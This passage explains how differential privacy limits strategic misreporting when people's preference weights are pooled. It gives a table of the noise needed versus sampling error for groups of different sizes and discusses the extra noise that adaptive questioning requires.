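*Differential privacy* is a stricter cap, originally meant to protect personal data. It requires that changing one person's answers never multiplies the probability of any result by more than e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. If a person's payoff is never negative, lying can't multiply her expected payoff by more than e^ε either, so with ε = 0.1 a lie can raise it by at most about 10.5%. If ten people lie together, the limit rises to e^(10ε), so they could in principle multiply their expected payoffs by up to about 2.7.

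The protection comes from random noise. For the mean of k weights between 0 and 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/(kε). The table uses ε = 0.1 and compares this noise with sampling error for people whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| People | Added noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
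| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

With five directors, the noise is larger than the whole scale. It takes about 280 people to bring the noise down to 0.05, and 5,000 to bring it down to the size of the sampling error. A cap like this suits a developer with thousands of labellers, but not a committee. It also gives people less reason to answer carefully, because an honest answer changes the result as little as a false one.

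Adaptive questioning requires even more noise if one person's answers affect the questions that others receive, because the noise then has to cover the choice of questions as well as the final result. Under the simplest accounting, a learner that uses everyone's answers to choose questions in ten rounds can use only a tenth of ε in each round, so every choice needs ten times as much noise. This noise keeps the questions from revealing much about any one person's answers. A learner that bases each person's questions only on that person's answers needs noise only when it pools the results.
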